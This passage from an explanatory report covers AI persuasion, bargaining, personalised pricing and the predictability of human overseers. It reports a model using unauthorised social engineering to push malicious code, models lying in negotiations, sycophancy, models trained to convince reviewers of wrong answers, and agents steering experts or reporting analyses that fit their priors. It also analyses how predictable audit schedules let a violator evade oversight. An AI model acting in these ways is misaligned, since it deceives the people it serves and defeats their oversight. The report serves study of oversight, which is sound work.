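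In the policy studies, the researchers found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions usually had about the same effect on people. In the policy studies, both strengthened and reversed opinions more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. The explicit tactics did increase the effect in two cases, strengthening people's initial investment preferences and reversing their preferences between supplements.

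People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more often where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. No individual tactic was significantly correlated with what people did afterwards, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

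Together with Sabour's results, this suggests that most of the harm comes from the AI's hidden aim and that psychological tactics add little on average. But the Google DeepMind studies didn't test highly personalised manipulation or focus on vulnerable people, for whom the right tactic might matter more. Effects in India also differed significantly from those in the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model of how Americans respond may predict poorly elsewhere.

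### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) accepts that AI outperforms human experts at persuasion in experiments but sees no evidence of comparable influence in the real world. Linch (2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*) also thinks the advantage probably doesn't extend outside the lab.

One likely reason is that researchers pay people to start a conversation, while a campaign has to interest them first. If a chatbot moves opinion by ten points but only one person in fifty agrees to talk to it, the average effect on everyone contacted is 0.2 points. Prediction might help more in choosing whom to contact than in the conversation itself, by identifying who would reply or who is still undecided. The persuasion experiments give no evidence on this, because the researchers had already recruited the people and chosen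 the topics.

The attention problem is smaller when people seek out the assistant themselves. A company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention and often a long record of what they have asked. ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, describes an experiment in which 265 people had €15 to spend on clothing from Amazon and could keep the rest. People who shopped with a chatbot tended to spend more than those who used ordinary search, without getting better products.

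Some attempts by AI to influence people already happen outside experiments. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes one from that summer. A model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering, without permission, to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

### Does disclosure protect people?

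If hidden aims are the main danger, an obvious remedy is to reveal them. *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (University of Bayreuth, 2026) reports a test of this with 3,700 people, who earned more if they chose better between two funds. Both funds tracked the same fictional stock index but charged different fees. Each was cheaper on one of its two fees, but for any given contribution, one fund was cheaper overall.

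Without advice, 64% of participants picked the better fund. About 87% did with correct advice from a chatbot, and about 34% did with incorrect advice. Some participants instead used a "bank AI" and learned that the bank could profit from their choice, but this disclosure did not measurably reduce the chatbot's influence.

Financial knowledge didn't protect people much either. Those who invested larger amounts tended to know more about finance. Over 87% of them chose correctly on their own, but fewer than half did when a chatbot gave them misleading advice.

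People could learn from the warning that the bank had an interest, but not which fund it preferred or whether the advice was wrong. Ignoring the adviser would have been a mistake when the advice was good. Among people investing smaller amounts, 28% chose correctly on their own, compared with more than 85% of those who got good advice from the bank AI. A more specific warning might work better. A fee calculator might have helped more than a warning, because people could have used it to check the recommendation, but few decisions have an answer that is so easy to check.

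### The European ban and its harm threshold

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative practices since February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm".

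The threshold keeps ordinary advertising legal, but it may also exclude many of the effects that researchers have measured. If a chatbot steered ten million customers to a fund that cost each of them €10 more, they would lose €100 million in total, but no customer would lose much. The Act mentions harm to groups, and its introductory text mentions harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could argue that the Act covers this case. In *Here’s How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, Skladany objects that the same text permits compulsion loops, the cycles of action and reward that keep people playing a video game, unless they cause significant harm.

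The ban's focus on techniques also makes some influence hard to detect. In the Google DeepMind studies, a model told not to deceive anyone usually had as much influence as one told to manipulate. An investigator who looked only for guilt trips and false urgency would miss most of what the first model did. To detect its influence, the investigator would need to see the company's instructions to the model, or compare its recommendations with what would have served the customers best.

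Akbulut's team recommend measuring both the tactics a model uses and their effects on people. Tactics are easier to check before release, but in their studies the number of tactics poorly predicted how many people changed their minds. Testing the effects requires human participants, whom researchers can't ethically expose to significant harm. An experiment can therefore show that a system shifts small decisions, but a regulator still has to judge whether it would cause significant harm in real decisions.

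### Removing research on human weaknesses

Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, proposed in 2025 that lawmakers ban the use of behavioural economics and neuroscience research in AI training data, including work on framing, loss aversion, herd behaviour and the effects of time pressure. Skladany calls such limits "datarails" and argues that they would be more reliable than guardrails on a model's output, which users keep finding ways around.

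Skladany argues that retraining existing models to remove banned knowledge is expensive but possible, and that filtering a dataset in advance is easier than removing harmful posts from a social network as users upload them. To enforce the rule, governments could demand documentation, inspect random samples of training data and pay hackers to look for banned knowledge in finished models. The proposal allows for exceptions in medicine, public health and education.

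Skladany partly accepts a harder objection, that a model might discover human weaknesses from ordinary writing. Novels, sales scripts and internet arguments contain many examples of flattery, pressure and fear. Skladany replies that this possibility is no reason to make manipulation easier now.

The experiments suggest that the ban would also target the wrong data. Giving a model a list of psychological tactics added little to its influence, so removing the research behind those tactics might not reduce that influence much. The reward model that made chatbots more persuasive learned from records of conversations and the opinion changes that followed. Dezfouli's program learned to steer people's choices between two squares using only their choices and rewards. Companies with millions of users can collect similar records themselves.

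A ban could also do harm. A model with no information about framing or loss aversion would be worse at warning people about a misleading offer, and researchers could not easily use it to detect manipulation by other systems. A rule could instead limit training that uses records of earlier users' responses to make models better at changing people's opinions or purchases. This would more directly target the methods that worked in these experiments, but the rule would be difficult to write because developers use much the same records to learn which answers people find helpful.

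## What does prediction give a negotiator?

A negotiator who knows how far the other side will go can push for a deal close to that limit. Economists call the limit a reservation price, the worst price a buyer or seller would still accept. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $70 for a used bicycle and the seller would take as little as $40. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $30 of gains to divide. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit may settle for $55 for fear of losing the sale, but one who knows it can insist on $68, because the buyer still does slightly better by paying than by walking away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) studies AI agents that bargain over several rounds of offers and messages, each knowing only its own limit.

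### One seller and many buyers

Take a seller with no costs and a crowd of buyers whose reservation prices are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each buyer sees a price and can only take it or leave it. If everyone sees the same price P, the seller's average income per buyer, counting those who don't buy, is

P × (100 − P)/100.

The seller earns the most at P = 50, where half the buyers accept, for an average of 25 per buyer. Those who accept gain 25 on average, or 12.5 averaged across all buyers.

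Now suppose the seller can predict each reservation price to within a band of 20, such as 40 to 60. In the lowest band, the best price is 10, which half the buyers accept. In every other band, the best price is the bottom of the band, because a higher one loses more in missed sales than it adds. The seller earns an average of

(5 + 20 + 40 + 60 + 80)/5 = 41,

and the buyers gain an average of (2.5 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10)/5 = 8.5.

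| What the seller knows about each buyer | Buyers who trade | Seller earns | Buyers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| Whether the reservation price is above 50 | 75% | 31.3 | 15.6 |
| The reservation price to within a band of 20 | 90% | 41 | 8.5 |
| The exact reservation price | 100% | 50 | 0 |

More trades happen as the seller learns more, because people with low reservation prices are offered prices they can accept. Buyers as a group gain from the crudest prediction, because the seller charges 25 to the half of buyers with lower reservation prices and has no reason to charge the upper half more than 50. With finer predictions, the seller takes all of the extra gains and also part of what buyers gained before any prediction.

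The averages don't show that some buyers gain while others lose. Compared with a single price of 50, the bands of 20 make half the buyers better off (those with reservation prices between 10 and 60) and 40% worse off (those above 60). The buyers who lose are not necessarily rich. Someone may have a high reservation price only because they have no alternative, like a person who needs a ride to a hospital.

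A wrong prediction can also cost the seller a lot. If a buyer would pay up to 70, asking 65 loses the seller 5, but asking 75 loses the whole sale. A careful seller who is unsure of the buyer's limit therefore prices towards the bottom of the likely range, and the buyer keeps the difference between that price and the most they would have paid.

### Offers that people refuse

Real people also turn down deals that would leave them better off. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but as *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) explains, people often reject offers they find unfair. *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024) cites experiments in which people rejected offers of 10%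 of the money about 90% of the time. Proposers most commonly offered 40% to 50%.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the largest model tested predicted the general pattern of human responses in the ultimatum game, which is that people almost always accept half or more of the money and rarely accept a tenth or less. Smaller models predicted about the same acceptance rate whatever the offer. The game is so famous that the large model may have learned the results from its training text. Human proposers can do much the same without a model. *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) notes that they choose offers that maximise their earnings, given the chance of acceptance.

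To do better than this, a proposer has to know which responder will accept less. Suppose there is $10 to divide, half of responders accept $2 or more, and the other half insist on at least $4. Offering everyone $4 earns the proposer $6 each time. If the proposer can guess each responder's type with accuracy q and offers $2 to those who seem lenient, the average is

½ × (8q + 6(1 − q)) + ½ × 6q = 3 + 4q.

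With 70% accuracy, the proposer would earn $5.80, less than without any prediction. Predictions raise the proposer's earnings only above 75% accuracy, and even perfect ones add just a dollar. A shop that chooses which of two useful messages to send each customer can profit from any accuracy above 50%, because the wrong message still does some good, whereas a low offer to someone who will reject it ends the deal. Personal data have so far added little to predictions of people's choices in economic games, so it may be hard to predict a stranger's response with more than 75% accuracy.

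### Bargaining with GPT-5

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, a student was selling a property to GPT-5, and price was the only issue. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains on average. It was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may come from that role.

In half of those sessions, GPT-5 had two extra modules, one that tracked the talks and inferred the student's preferences and one that planned tactics for each round. The modules raised its share, but not significantly (p = 0.21). This comparison comes closest to testing whether prediction helps. Plain GPT-5 may already make the same inferences, and 34 sessions in each group may be too few to detect a useful improvement.

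The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several terms. The students, who had just been coached for this kind of negotiation, took 53.8% of the gains against GPT-5 with its modules, which was not significantly more than half. Newer models may well do better.

When a negotiation covers several terms, knowing what the other side wants can also increase the total gain. Suppose a job candidate values working from home at $10,000 a year and it costs the employer $2,000. If the employer allows it in exchange for a $6,000 salary cut, each side gains $4,000. An employer who knew exactly how much the candidate valued it could ask for a $9,500 cut, leaving the candidate a gain of only $500. The same knowledge can therefore help a negotiator find a trade and keep most of the gain. In another job-offer exercise, pairs of students achieved 87% of the largest possible total gain, while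 two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%.

A capable model doesn't always bargain hard. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of fairness. Programs that used Bayesian updating pushed hardest for gains and often rejected offers.

### CICERO

Meta's CICERO (2022) was an early agent that negotiated with people by planning around their predicted moves. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players talk in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so each must judge whether the others will keep their promises. CICERO used a model trained on human games to predict what every player would do, given the board and the messages so far. It looked for a move that would do well against those predictions while staying fairly close to how people play,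 then wrote messages to fit its plan. Training on human games mattered because an agent that trains only against copies of itself can learn conventions that people don't share.

In 40 anonymous online games, CICERO averaged a score of 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equally skilled players would average 14.3% each. But CICERO also planned well and kept up six conversations at once, so its score doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

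### Anthropic's marketplace

AI agents can also bargain on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long marketplace in which the company's Claude models traded belongings for 69 of its employees. Each agent had $100 to spend and instructions from a short interview about what the person wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The employees could not intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

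Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. In one case, the same buyer agreed to pay $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

People's fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. On this scale, 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 meant unfair to the other, so deals that were unfair in opposite directions could average out to 4. But people's satisfaction with their deals didn't differ significantly between the models either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

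The experiment measures overall bargaining skill and does not separate out how well the models predict people. Both sides of every deal were AI agents, and Opus may have won by setting better opening prices or finding more eager buyers. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing bids raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

The agents did sometimes predict their own users' tastes, with mixed results. One bought its user the exact snowboard that he already owned.

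### Prices set for one person

An online shop can make each customer a different offer without haggling. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began studying this in 2024. FTC staff (2025) examined documents from six companies that sell pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. These tools can use a customer's location, purchase history and mouse movements to set prices, target discounts or decide which products appear first. In one example, a pharmacy leaves regular customers out of a promotion because it expects them to buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional buyers.

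The companies had at least 250 clients, according to the FTC's announcement, but all the published examples were hypothetical. The study therefore shows what the tools can do but not how often shops charge someone more because of a prediction about them. In October 2026, under new leadership, the agency said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the study, as Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*. It ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. The orders also cover gig workers' pay, where the equivalent of a buyer's limit is the lowest amount a driver will accept.

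*New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) describes two cases that the city council cited. In one, the price of a television rose by $100 from $499.99 once the customer had arrived outside the store. In the other, a grocery delivery platform's experiments produced prices that differed by up to 23% between individuals. The television case needs only a crude guess that someone who has driven to the store won't leave without buying. Price experiments require no prediction, but they produce the data a shop would need to learn who accepts a higher price.

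NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that the FTC lacks evidence of a widespread problem, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026). The published evidence doesn't establish one. But customers rarely see what others pay, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the practice is rare.

### Disclosure or a ban

The FTC has no general power to prohibit personalised prices, so its draft policy of August 2026 relies on existing law against unfair and deceptive practices. Where customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same, the draft calls for a business to disclose that a price is personalised, the basis for personalising it and the types of data used. The agency had not published a final version by mid-November. Since May 2022, the European Union has required online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price.

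Some American states and cities have gone further. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, Smalley (2026) lists bans in New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle. New York City's council passed a similar bill on November 12, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The bill was still awaiting the mayor's signature two days later and would take effect a year after becoming law. It would ban businesses from using algorithms and personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing, even if they disclose this in advance. Its exceptions include insurance, loyalty programmes that customers choose to join, and discounts for groups such as veterans and students.

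Disclosure leaves customers responsible for avoiding higher prices. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports objects that they should not have to read a notice on every item to do so, according to IAPP's *FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*. A notice also may not show whether a customer's price is higher or lower than other people's. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, points out that many personalised prices are discounts and suggests comparing them with the retailer's real internal baseline price. Printing that baseline next to the customer's price would inform customers better than a list of data types.

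A ban has drawbacks too. In the example with reservation prices from 0 to 100, going from bands of 20 back to a single price raises the buyers' average gain from 8.5 to 12.5, but 40% of buyers no longer trade. New York's exceptions could preserve some of those trades. For instance, people can still get a lower price by volunteering that they are students.

### What people can do themselves

A person can have their own agent negotiate for them. In Anthropic's mixed markets, Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents, although the items may have differed. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply deals, found that a more capable buyer did not necessarily get more for its side, because stronger models tended towards balanced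 splits.

An agent also has to know its user's limit, which the other side can try to find out. Anthropic warns that people may trick agents into revealing information they shouldn't. If the shop's owner also supplies the customer's agent, the owner could get the limit without tricking the agent.

Hiding information from sellers works less well when other buyers reveal theirs. Suppose buyers in the earlier example can prove which band of 20 they belong to. If the seller would otherwise charge everyone 50, buyers willing to pay between 10 and 60 gain by proving their band. The seller can then infer that most of the buyers who stay silent would pay more than 60, and can charge them 60 without knowing anything about them individually. Someone willing to pay 90 still does better by staying silent than by revealing that they are in the top band, where the price is 80, but they pay 10 more than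 when everyone was silent.

Bluffing is another way to conceal a limit, and AI agents already do it. When Zhu, Cui and colleagues had 13 models negotiate with one another, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% when it negotiated several terms and 50% when it negotiated only price, where claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents took a larger share of the gains, about two percentage points more for a typical difference in lying.

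A buyer can also commit to a limit. If a buyer who values something at 70 proves they will not pay more than 40, a seller with no costs earns more by accepting 40 than by refusing. The seller must know about the commitment before naming a price and believe the buyer will keep it. Software could make such promises more credible, but not perfectly so. In the same contests, one model accepted deals worse than walking away about 5% of the time. A shop that sets prices for millions of people may ignore one customer's commitment. A legal ban avoids this problem by committing the seller to one price for everyone.

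Refusing unfair offers can protect people because others predict the refusal. A proposer who expects a responder to reject $1 out of $10 has to offer more, while someone known to accept anything can expect very little. But people can only punish unfairness they recognise. The employees with weaker agents rated their deals as fair, and a customer who sees one personalised price can't tell what the next customer pays. Checking a second shop helps even if the customer doesn't know what others pay. If a rival sells the same product for 30, a buyer who would otherwise pay 90 has no reason to pay more than 30, however accurately the first shop predicted what they would pay.

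## What follows from predictable human overseers?

People oversee AI systems by rating a model's answers during training, approving an agent's actions while it works and reviewing its output. If their judgements are predictable, a system can end up producing whatever people will approve, which isn't always correct. Ordinary training can have this effect even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone.

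### Reward models as predictors of approval

The reward models that many developers use to train chatbots already predict human judgement. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen by a rater. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores.

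This formula has no term for correctness, so the scores reflect it only as far as raters recognise it. How much harm raters' mistakes do depends on whether the mistakes are predictable. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, and their mistakes are random. The errors average out and the correct answer ends up 0.85 points ahead, so a chatbot that maximises the score always gives the correct answer, even though 30% of the ratings were wrong.

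Now suppose one question in ten involves a popular misconception, and 70% of raters prefer the wrong answer to those questions. The reward model learns this too, and a chatbot that maximises the score gets all of those questions wrong. Raters prefer its answers 70% of the time in both cases, so approval alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Collecting more ratings from similar people only makes the reward model more certain of the wrong answer.

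Developers usually limit how far training can move a model. One such rule multiplies each output's old probability by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. If β is 0.5 and a wrong answer's reward is 0.85 points higher than the right answer's, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 5.5. A model that gave the wrong answer 20% of the time before training would then give it 58% of the time.

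### Flattery and convincing mistakes

The best-known predictable error human overseers make is to favour answers that agree with them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to what a model predicts the user wants to hear rather than to what is accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

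Telling a model not to flatter people may not stop it from doing so. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari et al., 2026) reports on 17,930 coded turns from conversations in which a GPT-4o agent helped people reflect on their careers. The agent kept to rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised people in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter them, and it almost never challenged them, although it was told to do so gently. Its users ended up more doubtful about their plans than people who worked through the same programme in a written survey. Harari and colleagues link this to the agent's habit of pressing hesitant people for a decision, so flattery may not have caused the harm.

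Users' choice of assistant can reinforce the same preference. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people compared two advisers. One shared their values but recommended a different decision, and the other recommended the decision they favoured but for different reasons. When people could read the advice, they picked the first adviser about ten percentage points more often than the second, but nearly all of that lead disappeared when they chose an adviser for new tasks.

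Flattery can change people's opinions, though. In an experiment with 30 decision tasks, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that advice from a sycophantic AI brought people's choices closer together. Of the experts surveyed, 82.3% had expected it to push choices further apart, as it would if it only backed each person's initial leaning.

People may also approve wrong answers because they are hard to check. In a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training a model on human approval made it better at convincing people it was right, but no better at difficult reading questions or programming tasks. After this training, people with only a few minutes to check accepted the model's wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

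Agents that do whole tasks raise the same problem. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Participants who delegated more work to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work. They completed less as a result, so an employer who counted only finished work would have rated them lower than people who checked less.

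### Fifty analysts and a set of coin flips

The clearest evidence on expert reviewers comes from Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) and the accompanying paper by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference (estimating the effects of policies, for example, from data) each spent about an hour working with the coding agent Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices they faced.

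| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All member farms | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Expand it |

Both options were defensible in every decision. For each decision and each analyst, a separate coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

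On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, 17 percentage points, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices largely determined whether the programme seemed worth its cost. The coin flips for those four decisions alone predicted 82% of final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% figure comes from an exploratory analysis and is rough, because there were only about three analysts for each of the 16 possible combinations of flips.

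In this experiment, the agent made the analysts predictable by steering them. Anyone who knew how the coins had landed could forecast their recommendations before they began work, without a model of the analysts. In most of the earlier experiments, a system had to predict people before it could steer them.

The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this influence. Afterwards, they remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The other 85% might not have denied its influence, since an analyst defending a statistical method will naturally give statistical reasons. But a manager who read only those justifications could easily take them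 for independent judgements. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six analysts guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that the agent's preferences were random.

### How far the result extends

The main effect is large enough that the small sample of fifty people doesn't matter much. Even if each analyst's four decisions counted as a single observation, the margin of error on the 86% would be about ten percentage points. The small sample is a bigger problem for finer questions. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, notes that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

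The setting probably made the analysts easier to influence. They knew the statistical methods but not farming. Someone who had run a cooperative for 20 years might have had firm views on whether large farms should count for more. The analysts also worked on a single task with synthetic data. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, adds that nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. It also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started.

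Following the agent wasn't a mistake, because both options were reasonable. The experiment therefore can't show whether these analysts would have accepted a bad option. They lost independence, but 凤凰网 reports that 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

Lost independence matters most when many people use the same model. When the researchers gave the agent no side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. Suppose two analysts would each split 50-50 on a decision if left alone, but both follow the same agent's preference 86% of the time. They would then agree with probability

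0.86² + 0.14² = 76%,

instead of 50%. A reader who took their agreement as confirmation would mostly be counting the agent's opinion twice.

An agent's starting beliefs can also shape a whole analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing prior beliefs analysed the same data on the same question and often reached opposite conclusions. After trying several analyses, they tended to report one that suited their prior belief. A reviewer who saw only the final analysis could not know about the others.

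Noticing the influence may not protect people. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI argued for an assigned ranking of stocks, and people moved further towards that ranking when the AI personalised the conversation to their context. They reported feeling more influenced than people whose conversations weren't personalised, but rated the AI about the same. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on issues such as the death penalty, and warning them beforehand made no difference.

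### How often people approve or interrupt agents

Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

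Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). But another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without understanding the work. Counts of interruptions also don't measure how many mistakes people missed.

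Among the company's business customers, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated requests. Claude Code therefore also lets users review the whole plan before the agent starts. The figures cover one company's products up to early 2026 and rely on Claude's own classification of what happened.

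A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a perfect overseer approves 99% of actions. An overseer who rejects one action in a hundred at random has the same approval rate but catches the harmful action only 1% of the time. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the quality of oversight from the approval rate alone, and need to check whether the rejected actions were the harmful ones.

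### Experts' judgements of research

Approval is much harder to predict when the work is complex. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

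With 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so 60% is only about twice that far above the 50% expected from guessing. The newer models may be no worse than the older one, but they show no sign of improvement on this task, and a model that could anticipate its reviewers should do well on it.

The models' poor scores don't seem to come from a general weakness at research. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently in designing experiments as the best human expert tested on each task, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Doing good research and knowing what other researchers will favour are evidently different skills. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same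 kinds of tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same specific approaches.

Part of the difficulty is that experts often disagree. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) also argue, in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, against treating scientists' evaluations as a fixed standard, because those evaluations change over time. AI judges are not a reliable substitute. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, three AI judges preferred analyses written with a set of structured prompts, while four human experts who judged the analyses blind were split.

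These results make it less likely that current models can tailor research proposals closely to expert reviewers. But even a weak predictor can help a system choose among many proposals, as it helped chatbots choose among persuasive replies. If a model's scores and the experts' opinions both follow bell curves, ranking 60% of pairs correctly implies a correlation of about 0.31 between the two. Submitting the highest-scoring of 12 proposals would then raise the experts' average opinion by about half a standard deviation.

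A model that predicts a reviewer's choices no better than chance would gain nothing this way, but it could still influence the reviewer by giving its opinion first, as Claude Code did with the analysts.

### Audits that nobody can predict

Overseers who can't check everything have to choose when to check, and their checks are less useful if others can predict those choices. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to inspect.

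Suppose that a violation gains 1 if nobody audits it, and that being caught costs 9. If the chance of an audit is a, the average result of a violation is

(1 − a) × 1 − a × 9 = 1 − 10a.

This is negative whenever a is above 10%, so auditing more often than that deters anyone who weighs the gain against the penalty. Suppose an overseer audits 20% of days, well above that threshold, but the chance of an audit is 5% on half the days and 35% on the other half.

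| What the violator knows | Chance of an audit | Average result of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| It is a low-audit day | 5% | +0.5 |
| It is a high-audit day | 35% | −2.5 |
| Only the overall rate | 20% | −1.0 |

A violator who can recognise the low-audit days gains by breaking the rule on those days, even though the overall audit rate is twice what deterrence requires. The overseer has to keep the chance of an audit above 10% every day, given everything the violator could know about the schedule.

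A random device does this, for the same reason that a fair coin protects a player of matching pennies. If it selects each day with a 20% chance, independently of the others, past audits don't help anyone predict the next one. People who choose the days themselves would probably space them too evenly, as they do when they make up coin flips. They may also be tempted to overrule the device. About one in nine ten-day stretches will contain no audit, and a supervisor who adds one whenever a gap seems too long makes the schedule partly predictable again.

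Committing to the device in advance also reduces the overseer's losses. Suppose the overseer loses 1 from each audit and 20 from each unnoticed violation, and an audit prevents the damage. An overseer who decides afresh every day will audit only if the chance of a violation is at least 5%, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. In equilibrium, violations happen on 5% of days and audits on 10%, and the overseer loses an average of 1 per day. An overseer who can credibly commit to auditing 11% of days deters all violations and loses only 0.11 per day. Without the commitment, the overseer would be tempted to stop auditing once the violations stopped.

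The game assumes a violator who responds to penalties. It's unclear what, if anything, an AI system would treat as a penalty, so deterrence may not work on it. Random audits would still find violations. If auditors check a random 20% of days and recognise every violation they look at, the chance that they miss all of 20 violations on separate days is about 1%.

That condition matters because random timing doesn't correct errors in the auditor's judgement. If auditors recognise only half of the violations they examine, the average result of a violation becomes 1 − 5a, and the audit rate has to exceed 20% to deter violations. If they always overlook a certain kind of violation, even auditing every day won't deter it.

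### Recording a judgement before the advice

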